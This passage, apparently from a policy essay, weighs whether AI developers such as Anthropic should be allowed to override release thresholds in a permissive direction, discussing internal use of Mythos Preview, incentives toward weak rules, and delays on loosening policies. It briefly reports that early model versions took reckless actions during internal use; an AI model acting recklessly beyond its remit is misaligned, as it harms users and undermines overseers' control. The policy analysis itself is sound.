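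One objection is that wrongly holding back a model isn't always safer than wrongly releasing it. Anthropic's case for version 3.0 implies that a delay can do harm by letting careless rivals take the lead. People who defend software also lose time without access to a model that finds flaws. These are good reasons to keep holds short and to offer partial access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. They are weaker reasons to let staff approve a release that the rule forbids, because the argument about rivals applies to nearly every model in a close race. If that argument is sound, developers should write it into the rule beforehand, as OpenAI did, rather than raise it in the week of a launch.

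A hold on public release also does not reduce the risks from using the model inside the company. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour review that was the company's first such review before internal use. Anthropic reports that early versions took some reckless actions. A one-way override would have to cover internal use as well, where a hold is more disruptive because staff rely on the model for their work.

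The arrangement could also encourage weak rules. A company that can always choose to be stricter has less reason to write strict thresholds, and it gets credit for restraint each time it does more than it promised. Outsiders could insist on ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 as long as Anthropic couldn't rule out the danger. They had no such basis for insisting on the restrictions on Mythos Preview, and the company might not show the same restraint if it were short of money or had a different chief executive. When an override was justified and the same facts are likely to recur, the company should turn it into a threshold or a precaution clause.

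The most serious problem with banning permissive overrides is that the company can still reach the same result in other ways. It can decide that a test was conclusive, that a threshold means something narrower than its wording, or that a safeguard is good enough. An outside reviewer who sees the full evidence could check such decisions. Anthropic's policy provides for one in some circumstances, but the company's executives still decide.

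Anthropic can also amend its policy. Its board must approve any change after consulting the trust, but the change can take effect on the day the company publishes it. A stronger arrangement would apply stricter rules at once but delay looser ones, perhaps by six months, and would not apply the looser rules to models already in training. Six months is a long time in this industry, though, and a company that kept to the delay could lose ground to a rival that had made no such commitment.
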